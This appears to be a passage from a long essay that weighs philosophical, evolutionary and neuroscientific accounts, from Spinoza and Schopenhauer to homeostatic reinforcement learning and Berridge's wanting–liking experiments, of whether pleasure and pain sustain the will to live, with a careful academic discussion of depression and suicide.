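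Striving therefore comes before joy, which is a sign that the striving is succeeding. Brandon Smith argues in *Healthy and Happy Natural Being* that Spinoza agrees with Epicurus about pleasure, even though putting striving first sounds Stoic. Spinoza and Epicurus both hold that pleasure is good by nature and necessarily connected with a creature's health. The Stoics accepted neither claim. On Spinoza's view, then, a person could not lose all joy while she was otherwise well.

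Spinoza would predict that a person without pleasure still strives to live, though with less power. He also held that the sadder someone is, the harder she will strive to remove the sadness. That fits a bereaved man who throws himself into work better than someone with severe depression, who often has too little energy to seek help. A follower of Spinoza could say that the striving is still there and that depression has reduced what it can achieve. But then we would need a way to detect the striving other than by what the person does.

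Spinoza's definitions also fit a worsening condition better than one that stays bad. If sadness is a passage to less power, a woman whose condition has been equally bad for six months no longer counts as sad, because she is not losing any more power. Brandon Smith reads Spinoza as linking pleasure to steady health as well as to improvement, and a similar account linking sadness to steady ill health would remove the difficulty.

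Spinoza concluded that nobody dies by suicide from the necessity of their own nature, and that external causes must have overcome anyone who does. In his account, these include hidden causes that act on the body and the imagination until the person takes on a nature contrary to their earlier one. Many families now speak of depression in a similar way, as something that happened to the person and changed them.

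"External" has to mean outside the person's essence, not just outside the body, since a brain disease is inside the body. But Spinoza gives no independent test of what belongs to a person's essence. If we call a cause external whenever it leads someone to harm herself, no case could count against his claim, and it has the same weakness as Pascal's. A candle also poses a problem, because once lit it seems to use itself up without outside help. Spinoza also called people who die by suicide weak-minded, but his argument doesn't support this, because if strong enough causes can overcome anyone, being overcome doesn't show that a person's mind is weak.

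### Food and stones

Joseph Butler, the bishop whose list of desires Hume extended, also argued that desire comes before pleasure. In his eleventh sermon, he says that people enjoy eating food but not swallowing a stone because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. Without appetites for particular things, nothing would please them more than anything else. So pleasure depends on desires for things other than pleasure, and a creature that wanted only to be happy would have no source of happiness.

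Hedonists reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, that people's only ultimate desire is for their own pleasure. A hedonist can agree that people want food before they enjoy eating it, but add that they want it only because they expect to enjoy it. The desire for pleasure would then produce the desire for food, which leads to eating and so to pleasure. Butler showed that the desire for food comes before the pleasure of eating, but not that it comes before the desire for pleasure. Some pleasures, such as the smell of lilac through an open window, also seem to need no earlier desire.

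The reply works better for adults than for infants. A baby who has never eaten can't expect to enjoy milk, so her first hunger can't depend on that expectation. If the desire for food is ultimate at the start of life, the hedonist has to say it later becomes instrumental, and it is hard to see why it should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that designing a study to separate the two kinds of motive would be a serious challenge.

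In his first sermon, Butler remarked that people with no conviction that life is desirable would still preserve it merely because they get hungry. He would therefore expect someone who has lost all pleasure to keep eating as long as she has an appetite. On his account, the danger is losing particular desires, and depression can take away appetite as well as enjoyment. His theory easily fits the patient who still goes to concerts but no longer enjoys the music, because Butler held that desire and pleasure are distinct. It fits less well with the patient who has no wish to cook but enjoys her sister's cooking, unless she was hungrier than she realised.

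### Attachment without a reason

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) agreed with the Stoics that attachment to life is basic, but he saw nothing wise or providential in it. He called it the will to live and described it as blind. In *The World as Will and Representation* he argued that this attachment can't rest on a judgement about life's worth, because animals fear death without knowing what it is, and people cling to life even when they think it consists mostly of suffering. He thought that anyone who added up the pleasures and pains would doubt whether life was worth having, but that people hold on to life without doing this calculation.

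On this view, losing all pleasure should not weaken a person's attachment to life, because pleasure was never the basis of that attachment. That would explain why so many people keep looking after themselves through months of depression. The argument from animals is weaker than it looks, because a hare that runs from a fox may fear the fox without having any attitude to death. People who say that life is mostly suffering may not believe it of their own lives, or may be waiting for the next good day.

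Leopardi's Metaphysician thought suicide proved that nobody loves life for itself. Schopenhauer drew the opposite conclusion, that a person who dies by suicide wants life and is protesting only against the conditions of her life. He regarded the act as futile and mistaken because it leaves the will to live intact.

Many people who have survived a suicidal crisis describe having wanted a different life rather than no life, so Schopenhauer's reading is probably right about some cases. But it is much closer to hedonism than he would have liked. If better conditions would restore a suicidal person's wish to go on, a hedonist will say that they wanted life only if it was bearable. Schopenhauer would answer that they want a bearable life because they want life. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, and both explain clinging to life and giving it up by a single desire, so suicide can't be used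 to decide between them. People who keep going with no prospect of better conditions are more informative, because only Schopenhauer's account predicts that they will.

### When the instinct fails

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, thought that the attachment to life was an instinct. His essay "Mourning and Melancholia" (1917) concerns melancholia, a condition that overlaps with what psychiatrists now call severe depression. He found it psychologically remarkable that melancholia overcomes "the instinct which compels every living thing to cling to life", because he believed that self-love was the original state of the mind and could hardly imagine how anyone could consent to their own destruction.

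Freud's "Mourning and Melancholia" compares grief with melancholia. A man whose wife has died may lose interest in everything that does not concern her and be unable to imagine loving anyone else. Melancholic patients have the same symptoms, but they also think themselves worthless and reproach themselves, often savagely. Freud wrote that in mourning the world has become poor and empty, while in melancholia the self has. If both conditions take away pleasure but only melancholia overcomes the instinct to live, then the loss of pleasure can't be what overcomes that instinct.

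Freud himself thought that the patient has redirected at herself the anger she first felt towards someone she loved and lost. On this theory, she stops trying to preserve herself because she has come to treat herself as an enemy. He would expect a person who has lost all pleasure but doesn't hate herself to keep clinging to life.

Freud's contrast between mourning and melancholia is too sharp. Some bereaved people become suicidal, and some people with depression feel empty without feeling guilty. Freud had only a few cases and said at the outset that he was not claiming his conclusions were generally valid. A few years later he also proposed a drive towards death, which makes it less clear that he regarded clinging to life as basic. He did notice, however, that melancholia passes after a time, as mourning does, so whatever overcomes the instinct to cling to life does not usually destroy it.

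### Projects and the dying person

In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) distinguished two kinds of desire. Some desires are conditional on being alive. A woman may want a good dentist, but only if she is going to be alive, so this desire gives her no reason to go on living. She may also want to finish a novel or bring up her son, and these desires don't depend on assuming that she will be alive. Williams called them categorical. They give her a reason to go on living other than instinct or the prospect of happiness, because she has to be alive to fulfill them.

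Williams thought that categorical desires could carry someone through unpleasant times, even times she expects to stay unpleasant. So he would expect a person who has lost all pleasure to still want to live if she cares about her projects. If she stopped caring about all of them, she would lose this reason for living, though a bare drive to survive might remain. On his view, the wish to live depends on other desires, but those need not be desires for happiness. In Cicero, Cato makes the related point that nobody would choose to live alone in a desert, even with an endless supply of pleasures.

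These theories differ on why a dying woman might fight to stay alive though she expects much pain and little or no pleasure. Suppose she is writing letters for her children to open after her death. Writing is painful, and she will never see them read the letters. Her project gives her a reason to live until she has finished, though she expects no later pleasure from it. This example separates the theories better than one in which she is waiting for her grandson to be born. Williams could explain why she fights in that case, but so could a hedonist, because seeing the baby would make her happy.

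The hedonist may answer that she enjoys imagining her children reading the letters. Perhaps she does, but she would hardly enjoy it unless she already cared about what the letters would do for them. This is Butler's point about food and stones, and it is more convincing here because it is much less likely that she came to care about her children in order to enjoy thinking about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets a fair standard for such disputes, which is that the hedonist's story has to be not just possible but more plausible than what we seem to learn from experience about the motive.

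We would learn more from what she does after the last letter. If she wanted to live only for the project, she should become readier to die once she has finished it, or once her sister has offered to finish the letters just as well. If she fights as hard as before to stay alive, she must have another project or an attachment to life itself, which the Stoics, Augustine and Schopenhauer would expect. Some of what looks like fighting may also be reflex, since a body struggles for breath whatever the person wants.

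If she does fight on, knowing that only pain is left, that is strong evidence against inferential hedonism. Reinforcement hedonism can still explain it, because a wish to live that seventy years of enjoyment have strengthened could easily outlast a few weeks of pain.

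## Why would evolution use pleasure and pain to keep animals alive?

Natural selection favours traits that help animals leave more descendants. It favours survival only as far as survival helps an animal or its relatives to reproduce, and happiness only if happier animals survive or reproduce better. A Pacific salmon dies soon after it spawns, and some birds risk their lives to lead a fox away from the nest. The evolutionary version of the happiness claim therefore needs a mechanism by which pleasure and pain help an animal survive better than reflexes and habits alone would, because it can't rest on the idea that animals evolved to be happy, or even to live long.

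### Rats, sugar water and sickness

Anthony Dickinson has proposed such a mechanism. As Garson describes the theory, two systems produce behaviour. One consists of reflexes, conditioned associations and habits, and it responds to the body's needs, such as a shortage of water or the presence of a poison. The other consists of goals and beliefs about how to reach them. It is more flexible, but it can easily produce goals that harm the animal. Dickinson thinks that pleasure and pain connect the two systems. When a food has poisoned an animal, the next taste of it causes nausea, which lowers the value the animal places on the food in its later plans.

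The main evidence comes from rats. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes how Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats in a single session to press a lever for sugar water. They then gave the rats an injection that made them ill, immediately or after a delay. Later they let the rats press the lever again but gave them no sugar water.

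If the rats had learned from a single bout of illness that sugar water leads to sickness, those injected immediately should have pressed less from then on. Dickinson's theory predicts that they would press less only after tasting the sugar water again and finding that it now disgusted them. As the theory predicts, only rats that had tasted it again after the illness pressed less, while the others kept pressing for a drink that would have sickened them.

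Robert Rescorla, another psychologist, got a different result. His rats cut back on the action that had earned the food paired with illness, although they had not tasted the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how close the action was to the food, so they trained half their rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half to do the reverse. In the first experiment, eight rats became ill straight after earning sugar water, and eight others became ill six hours later. The next day, the rats that had become ill straight away performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In the second experiment, all sixteen rats became ill straight away, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again. These rats performed the first action less than the rest, but tasting the sugar water again did not further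 change how often they performed the second.

So renewed experience of a reward matters for actions that are some way from it, but an action right beside it can change without that experience. Similarly, Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a signal meant a revoltingly salty drink. When they later depleted the rats' bodies of salt, the rats approached the signal eagerly before they had ever found the taste pleasant. The LessWrong article *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* notes that this seems to contradict Dickinson's result. The two may be compatible if approaching a signal works more like an action right beside the reward than one further away. Even so, a bodily need can redirect behaviour without the animal first learning anything from pleasure.

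The rats in these experiments seem to have wanted sugar water, and a bad experience made them want it less. Nothing suggests that they were aiming at pleasure. Garson therefore takes Dickinson's theory to support reinforcement hedonism, the view that desires last only because they are associated with pleasure. He concedes that an inferential hedonist could say that the rats wanted the drink for its pleasant taste and gave it up when the taste became unpleasant. He prefers reinforcement hedonism because of a separate argument that inferential hedonism is unlikely to have evolved.

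If experience sets the value of a goal, someone who loses the ability to enjoy things might go on wanting food until she had eaten several meals without enjoying them. Her goals would then fade one at a time, as she learned that each no longer brought pleasure. But this kind of learning can't set a value on life as a whole, because no animal learns what being alive is worth by comparing it with being dead. Dickinson's mechanism could keep an animal alive by attaching value to water, food and warmth, even if the animal never had the goal of staying alive.

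### Reward as a fall in need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, described the link between reward and bodily need mathematically by combining two older ideas. The first, from physiology, is that the body holds its temperature, water and sugar near certain levels, called set points. The second is reinforcement learning, a theory used in neuroscience and computing to describe how an animal or program learns to collect as much reward as it can. This theory doesn't explain what makes something rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin proposed that an outcome is rewarding when it brings the body closer to its set points.

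They first define drive, the animal's overall distance from its set points:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward from an outcome is then the amount by which drive falls:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

The symbols are:

- *H*, the present state of the body, made up of the levels *hᵢ* of energy, water, temperature and so on
- *hᵢ\**, the set point for each of these
- *K*, the change that the outcome makes to the body, such as the energy in a meal
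- *n* and *m*, two numbers that control how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from its set points, with *n* larger than *m* and both larger than 1

Suppose that an animal's set point for energy is 100 units, that *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, and that its other needs are satisfied. Drive is then the square of the shortage. A hungry animal at 90 units has a drive of 10², or 100. If it eats a meal worth 4 units, its shortage falls to 6 and its drive to 36, so the reward is 64. The same meal is worth different amounts in other conditions:

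| State before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy at 90 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| Energy at 96 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Energy at 100 | 0 | 16 | −16 |
| Energy at 90, and water also 10 below its set point | 141 | 106 | 35 |

Food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and eating beyond the set point is punishing. Thirst reduces the reward of food, because the meal then removes a smaller share of the animal's total need. The equations also imply that animals prefer a certain meal to a gamble that offers the same amount of food on average. For the animal at 90 units, a certain meal of 5 units brings a reward of 75, while an even chance of 10 units or nothing brings an average reward of 50.

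Keramati and Gutkin proved that, under these definitions, collecting the most reward and staying closest to the set points are the same thing, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. If a reward counts for a fraction γ of its value with each step of delay, then for any path that starts at drive D₀ and ends at the set point:

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

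Because D₀ is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, maximizing the left side minimizes the total drive. With γ at 0.9, if the hungry animal goes from 90 units to 96 and then to 100, its rewards are 84 and 16, for a discounted total of 98.4. If it first drops to 86 and then rises to 100, its rewards are −96 and 196, for a discounted total of 80.4. Without discounting, both paths would total 100, and the animal would have no reason to avoid coming close to starvation as long as it recovered afterwards.

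The proof is sound, but much of the result comes from defining reward as a fall in drive, and real pleasure fits that definition only roughly. In an experiment from 1969, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths but not one that delivered it straight to their stomachs, although both relieved their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin infer that animals estimate from taste how much good a food or drink will do them. The proof holds only while these estimates are right on average, and they can be wrong. Saccharin, for example, tastes of energy it doesn't contain. When Keramati and Gutkin added a bonus for very tasty food to their equation, their simulated animals settled at a level above the set point.

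The model helps explain how an animal could protect itself before anything has gone wrong. When a signal regularly came before an injection of alcohol, which cools the body, rats' temperatures fell less each day, and after eight days the drop had gone. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperatures rose above normal because their bodies had learned to prepare for the cold. Simulated animals learned the same response because it kept them closer to their set point and so earned more reward.

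In another simulation, 100,000 agents started 30 units from the set point, with no information about which actions were good for them. Over 1,500 steps, none strayed further than 61 units, because each move away brought a punishment that made the next such move less likely. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals could learn in this way to avoid deadly states without ever visiting them. But these agents couldn't die, and if the fatal limit had been 50 units, at least one would have crossed it, which suggests that learning from reward also needs some inborn protection.

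These programs presumably felt nothing. They show that a signal tracking bodily need can keep a creature out of danger, but not that the creature has to feel the signal. Reward in this model also doesn't measure happiness, since an animal whose needs are always satisfied gets none, while a starving one can get more in total because it starts off worse. The model explains why animals tend towards stability, but not why they would pursue lasting pleasure.

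Keramati and Gutkin say they can't yet account for rewards that aren't tied to a bodily set point, such as company and novelty. They also say that animals sometimes give up their own safety for their young. Two later studies in the same framework, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, are also about nutrients.

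The model also leaves out mood and the idea of death. A woman with severe depression may be well fed, warm and rested, so the model would put her drive close to zero even though she is miserable. Its agents can't represent their own deaths, so it can't describe a choice about whether to go on living. The model supports the evolutionary version of the claim well for eating, drinking and keeping warm, but that support doesn't extend to deliberate choices about life.

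### Would a direct desire be more reliable?

The evolutionary argument against inferential hedonism comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, in their book *Unto Others* (1998). They asked how natural selection could have led parents to look after their children. One possibility is that parents want their children to do well for the children's own sake. Another is that parents want only their own pleasure, but caring for children pleases them. In Garson's account, the argument runs:

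1. Both designs use the same machinery of beliefs and desires, so either could have arisen in our ancestors.
2. Neither design uses noticeably more energy than the other, because they differ only in what the desires are about.
3. The direct desire is more reliable, because a parent who cares only for the sake of pleasure will stop caring if she no longer believes that it pleases her.
4. So the direct desire is more likely to have evolved.

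Sober and Wilson were writing about parental care, but the argument can be extended to survival. Suppose one creature wants to escape danger as an end in itself, and this desire makes it act 999 times in 1,000. A second creature wants only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. To act, it needs an equally reliable desire and also a belief that escaping will spare it pain or bring it pleasure. If it has that belief 999 times in 1,000, it acts 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%, of the time. The chance of responding to all of ten dangers is 99.0% for the first creature and 98.0% for the second. The gap is small, but natural selection can act on small differences over many generations.

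A depressed mood could make the gap much larger. If, one time in ten, a depressed creature expects no benefit from escaping, the reliability of the extra link falls to 0.9. Its chance of responding to all ten dangers then falls to about 35%, while a creature with a direct desire stays at 99.0%.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that depression does not affect the direct desire, which may be false. It also treats the failures as independent, whereas a mood lasts for weeks and could affect all ten occasions at once. Still, it shows the risk of making survival depend on a single link that low mood can weaken. A creature with both kinds of motive would do best. If either motive were enough to make it act, and the two failed independently, it would fail to act on only about one danger in 10,000, even while depressed. Most people with depression live through their episodes,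 and having both motives explains this more easily than relying on expected pleasure alone.

The first step of the argument may fail when it is extended to survival, because a direct desire to live may not have been available for selection to favour. In the original argument, a parent can see and hear her child, so she can easily form a desire about the child. A desire to stay alive requires some idea of one's own life, which most animals probably lack. Direct desires for water, warmth and distance from a predator would have been available, and together they would keep an animal alive. So the argument supports a collection of particular desires, like the appetites in Butler's sermons, better than it supports a single desire to live.

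The philosopher Stephen Stich rejects Sober and Wilson's conclusion, arguing in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* that none of their arguments is convincing. According to Garson, his main reply is that the belief connecting care with pleasure might be so deeply fixed that no evidence could dislodge it. A parent with such a belief would keep caring for her children through any number of miserable nights, just as a parent with a direct desire would. Natural selection would then have no difference in behaviour to act on.

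Applied to survival, this reply would let inferential hedonists explain why some people stay alive without hope. A woman might sincerely say that nothing good lies ahead, while a deeper belief that life will bring pleasure keeps her going. But if evidence and despair can't change that belief, then losing hope can't explain why some people stop protecting their lives, and inferential hedonists would need another explanation.

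Garson answers that Stich narrows the gap in reliability but doesn't close it. Stich's parent needs a desire for pleasure, a fixed belief and a desire for the child's welfare that follows from them, while Sober and Wilson's parent needs only the desire for the child's welfare. Each extra part could fail, for instance if a mutation stops the fixed belief from developing. This is right, but the advantage may now be tiny, and Stich also points out that a better design doesn't always evolve. Garson calls the argument strong but says other evidence could defeat it.

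The argument doesn't affect reinforcement hedonism in the same way, because that view is compatible with direct desires. Its rival would be some other process that keeps desires going without pleasure. The two processes would rely on different brain mechanisms, so we can't assume that they use the same amount of energy, and the second step of the argument no longer holds. Nobody knows which would use less energy.

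Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument is also in tension with their earlier claim that psychological evidence can't refute hedonism. They argued that a hedonist can always find a way to reinterpret the facts. But if every unselfish motive really could be reinterpreted as a hedonistic one that leads to the same behaviour, a hedonistic design could do everything a direct desire does, including producing equally reliable care for children. Selection would then favour neither, which would weaken their case that evolution can settle the matter.

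Sober and Wilson could reply that a hedonist can explain any single action in hedonist terms after it happens, but that the two designs would still fail under different conditions. This seems to be their best answer, but it requires giving up the claim that psychological evidence can't help. If the designs fail under different conditions, we can compare them by studying people whose expectations of pleasure have collapsed. Severe depression is one of the few conditions in which that happens.

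### Happiness as a protection

C. A. Soper, a psychotherapist who later took a doctorate in evolutionary psychology, proposes that happiness and the love of life evolved partly because they stopped our ancestors from ending their lives. In *Towards solving the evolutionary puzzle of suicide* (2017), he argues that suicide is most likely a side effect of two adaptations, which he calls "pain and brain". Pain, including emotional pain, drives animals to escape from whatever is hurting them. Human intelligence lets people think about the future and understand death. Together, they made suicide possible.

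The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey takes a similar view in *The Lure of Death* (2018). He proposes that human beings at some point came to understand, as no other animal does, that death ends a person's mental as well as bodily presence in the world. People in pain could then come to see death as their only escape. In most cases they are mistaken, because suicidal crises usually pass and treatment can relieve the pain behind them.

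If this danger arose among our ancestors, it would have reduced their chances of leaving descendants, and selection would have favoured anything that protected them from it. Shackelford (2021), in a foreword to one of Soper's books, explains that Soper asked why more people don't die by suicide. Soper's answer is that people have several layers of protection. The first is a normal mood slightly better than neutral, which keeps them hopeful in bad times. *Review of The Evolution of Life Worth Living* describes that book's main idea as a zest for happiness and meaning that leads people to choose life even when their suffering seems unbearable.

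Several facts fit Soper's theory. In *Evolution and suicide*, Abed and St John-Smith (2024) note that suicide seems to occur only in humans, is extremely rare before the age of ten, and is absent among people with severe intellectual disabilities. They also note that clinicians can't reliably predict who will die by suicide. Soper expects this, because selection would already have made use of any warning sign that worked. Abed and St John-Smith, both psychiatrists, consider his theory the most persuasive evolutionary account of suicide so far.

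The evidence that suicide requires an understanding of death is much stronger than the evidence that happiness evolved to prevent suicide. The pattern of suicide by age and ability supports the first claim, but the first could be true without the second. Failures to predict suicide don't show much either, since any rare event is hard to predict in individuals. Whether other animals can end their own lives is also disputed. The philosopher David Peña-Guzmán argued that some can. Soper and Shackelford replied that such a capacity would hardly have survived selection in an animal without defences against it. Their reply is a reason to doubt his examples, but it assumes that selection works as their theory requires.

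Showing that happiness is one of the defences is harder still. If other mammals feel pleasure, it is far older than the human species, so the theory can explain at most why people are more cheerful or hopeful than they would otherwise be. Hope also has other uses, such as keeping a hunter out after a bad morning. Small children are often happy years before they understand death, though a defence might develop before it is needed. To test the idea, researchers would have to find a feature of human happiness that protection against suicide explains and these other uses do not.

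The most disputed part of the theory concerns mental illness. Swanepoel and Soper (2024), in *Mental disorders may prevent, not cause, suicide*, propose that some symptoms of depression and other disorders act as a last line of defence. On this view, numbness dulls the pain, and loss of energy and concentration makes it harder to act. Abed and St John-Smith think that this is the least supported part of the theory. They object that:

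- Mild and moderate depression removes the hopeful mood that is supposed to protect people, but leaves most of their energy and ability to plan.
- Worldwide, about 2.3 men die by suicide for every woman. If mental disorders were what protected women, severe disorders should be more common among them, but schizophrenia, for example, is about 1.4 times as common in men.
- Severe long-term physical pain should also set off these defences. Patients in pain clinics do have more anxiety and depression, but nobody has reported that they have more psychotic illness.
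- Some disorders last for one short episode and others for a lifetime, which is hard to explain by a single cause.

The first objection is the most serious because it identifies a conflict between two of Soper's proposed defences. If a hopeful mood protects people, an illness that takes it away should put them at greater risk unless the numbness more than makes up for the loss, and there is no good evidence that it does. So the proposal is no reason to leave depression untreated. The idea that happiness helps to protect life doesn't depend on the proposal and would be easier to defend without it.

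## Can self-protection work without pleasure, pain or fear?

If pleasure and pain evolved to keep animals alive, an animal that loses one of them should look after itself less well. Researchers have tested this by damaging parts of the brain in rats and mice. Similar evidence comes from people whom rare diseases or injuries have left unable to feel pain, without fear of outside threats, or with almost no drive to do anything. Damage rarely affects only one function, so each case could have other explanations.

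### Wanting food and liking it

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produces pleasure, and many still did in the 2000s. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) describes how his experiments on rats changed his mind. He now distinguishes wanting, a pull towards a reward that a sight or smell can set off, from liking, the enjoyment of the reward. Wanting in this sense also differs from a desire based on beliefs. Someone who has quit smoking may feel the pull of a cigarette even though he has decided he is better off without it.

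How much an animal eats depends on wanting as well as liking, so researchers need another way to measure liking. They put liquid straight into a rat's mouth and count its facial reactions. A sweet taste makes the rat stick out its tongue and lick its paws, and a bitter taste makes it gape and rub its chin. Human babies react similarly. Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015), in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, argue that these reactions are not just reflexes to sweetness, because a hungry rat shows more signs of liking sugar than a full one, and a rat that became ill after eating sugar gapes at it. But rats still react this way after surgeons have cut off the forebrain, so the reactions don't prove that the rat feels anything. Berridge uses "liking" for a reaction that the animal may or may not feel.

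When his group destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats stopped eating but reacted to sugar as they had before. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region that helps to control hunger, made rats eat over four times as much, but they showed no more signs of liking sugar and, if anything, more signs of disgust.

The geneticist Richard Palmiter's group found the same pattern in mice that couldn't make dopamine in the neurons that normally use it. According to *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic* (1995), the mice stopped feeding a few weeks after birth and died unless they were treated. Within minutes of an injection of L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, they were eating more than normal mice. The group later found that these mice preferred sweet water to plain water even without dopamine, so a mouse can starve even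 when it has food it likes.

Mice without dopamine also hardly move, so perhaps they starve because they can't get to the food. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* attributes the problem to motivation instead, because the mice pressed a lever for food as hard as normal mice once dopamine was restored to one part of the brain. But that part also helps to control movement, so the result doesn't rule out the first explanation. Animals with too much dopamine are better evidence, since weakness can't explain extra effort. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with 70% more dopamine than usual in the gaps between neurons. They wanted sweet food more than other mice did but didn't like it more.

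People's reports of what they feel agree with the animal results. Drugs that block dopamine make people want food, cocaine or heroin less, but people still rate the pleasure as highly as before. Berridge also writes that at least 15% of patients who take certain Parkinson's medicines, which act directly on dopamine receptors, develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping, apparently without enjoying these activities any more than they used to. The compulsions usually fade when doctors reduce the dose.

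An inferential hedonist can accept most of this, because a mouse that likes sugar but wants nothing has no desire for pleasure to act on. Addiction is harder for her to explain. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) argues that if dopamine caused pleasure, addicts whose dopamine systems had become oversensitive would enjoy their drugs more and could take less, which nobody thinks is true of addiction. Hedonists can say that addicts are escaping the misery of withdrawal, but cravings often last for years after withdrawal has ended. In one experiment, cocaine users worked for infusions too weak to feel and chose them over salt water. This comes close to the case Garson couldn't find, of someone who strongly wants a thing while believing it will bring no pleasure, though the users may have hoped for a stronger dose.

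### When sugar becomes disgusting

To show that eating needs enjoyment, researchers would have to remove liking and leave wanting intact. They have come closest by damaging the ventral pallidum, a small region deep in the front of the brain.

In 1951 two physiologists found that rats with damage around the lateral hypothalamus starved unless someone fed them through a tube. In 1962 another team found that such rats also resisted sweetened milk and let it dribble out. The damage in these early studies was large and extended into the ventral pallidum. When Howard Cromwell and Berridge made smaller injuries, rats stopped eating wherever the damage lay in this area, but only those with damage to the ventral pallidum reacted to sugar with disgust. Castro and colleagues report that later work traced this disgust to the rear half of the ventral pallidum, where briefly switching off neurons was enough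 to cause it.

Rats with pallidal damage stop liking food and stop eating, but the loss of pleasure may not be why they stop eating. Other rats in the experiment also stopped eating, although sugar didn't disgust them, so the rats with pallidal damage may have stopped wanting food too. They also feel disgust, which is itself a reason to refuse food. A rat that found all food neutral would be a fairer test, but these experiments didn't produce one.

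Drug injections into the same region, the ventral pallidum, provide clearer evidence about wanting. One drug made rats eat more wherever in the region researchers injected it, without changing their reactions to taste. Opioids increased both eating and liking, but only in a spot smaller than a cubic millimetre. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, have since mapped another spot where drugs increase liking. The brain areas that produce wanting are larger and more robust than those that produce liking, which may be why it is easier to make an animal eat than to make it enjoy its food.

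In a last example from rats, an animal that is short of salt seeks out the salty water it normally dislikes and shows signs of liking it. After damage to the central part of the amygdala, a region deep in each side of the brain, a rat that needs salt still shows the change from disgust to liking. But neither the need nor the liking makes it look for the salty water, or swallow more when the water is already in its mouth.

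### Children who feel no pain

Congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis is an inherited disorder in which a child can't feel pain or temperature and can't sweat properly. The medical literature contains fewer than 300 well-documented cases. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain and Anhidrosis With Orthopedic and Self‐Injury Complications* (Amin, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-year-old boy with a broken thigh bone, repeated fevers and injuries he had caused himself.

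*Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children* covers ten children treated at two Paris hospitals between 2010 and 2024 for bone and joint damage linked to loss of sensation. Six of them had been unable to feel pain from birth. Most injuries of this kind begin with a minor knock. They often go unnoticed, and without treatment they can lead to severe disability. A child who cracks a bone in her foot and feels nothing will probably keep running on it. Pain would have made her stop and kept her off the foot while the bone healed.

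*Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* reports that in earlier studies almost 20% of children with the disorder died before the age of three. The loss of pain alone doesn't explain that figure, because the children also can't cool themselves by sweating, and their fevers can quickly become fatal. Survival has also improved a good deal with earlier diagnosis and closer supervision, although the children still feel no pain. Adults who check a child's feet every evening and take her temperature provide some of the protection that pain gives other children.

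These cases support the evolutionary version of the happiness claim, at least for injury, but they don't show that the unpleasant feeling itself protects people. The children lack the nerve signals that damage normally triggers, so they lack both the feeling and the reflexes that depend on those signals. A signal that made a child drop a hot pan and rest a burned hand might protect her just as well without hurting. The cases also provide little evidence for or against inferential hedonism. The disorder takes away bodily pain, not grief or dread, and someone who has never felt a burn can still learn that fire kills and keep away from it because she wants to live.

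### A woman without fear of snakes

S.M. is an American woman who lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The amygdala helps people and other animals learn about threats and react to them. People with this damage have trouble recognising fear in other people's faces and don't learn to react to a signal that something unpleasant is coming. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* lists further losses, including a weaker startle when shown something threatening.

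When researchers took S.M. to see live snakes and spiders and then through a haunted house, she was curious but not afraid. She has survived into middle age, although people have threatened her with a knife and with a gun. Her history suggests that fear protects people from outside threats, but that a person can survive without much of it, perhaps because she knows what is dangerous even when it doesn't frighten her. We can't work out from one case how much her lack of fear raised her risk.

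Researchers then gave S.M. and other patients with the same damage a breath of air rich in carbon dioxide, which briefly causes a feeling of suffocation. *Understanding rat emotional responses to CO2* reports that the patients felt fear and panic, though external threats had not frightened them. Healthy people normally react this way too. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007) tested 64 healthy volunteers, whose distress rose with the dose and matched the psychiatric definition of panic. But patients with amygdala damage seem to panic more often than other people. *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* suggests that a healthy amygdala may help to hold panic back.

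The brain therefore has at least one alarm for danger inside the body that doesn't need the amygdala. This makes Hume's "horror of death" look more like several motives than one, and people can lose them separately. The panic also doesn't depend on any view about whether life is worth living. A hedonist can reply that panic is extremely unpleasant and that S.M. wanted it to stop. That is probably true. S.M. has lost one kind of unpleasant feeling but kept others, so her case doesn't test hedonism as a whole.

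### Does fear have to be felt?

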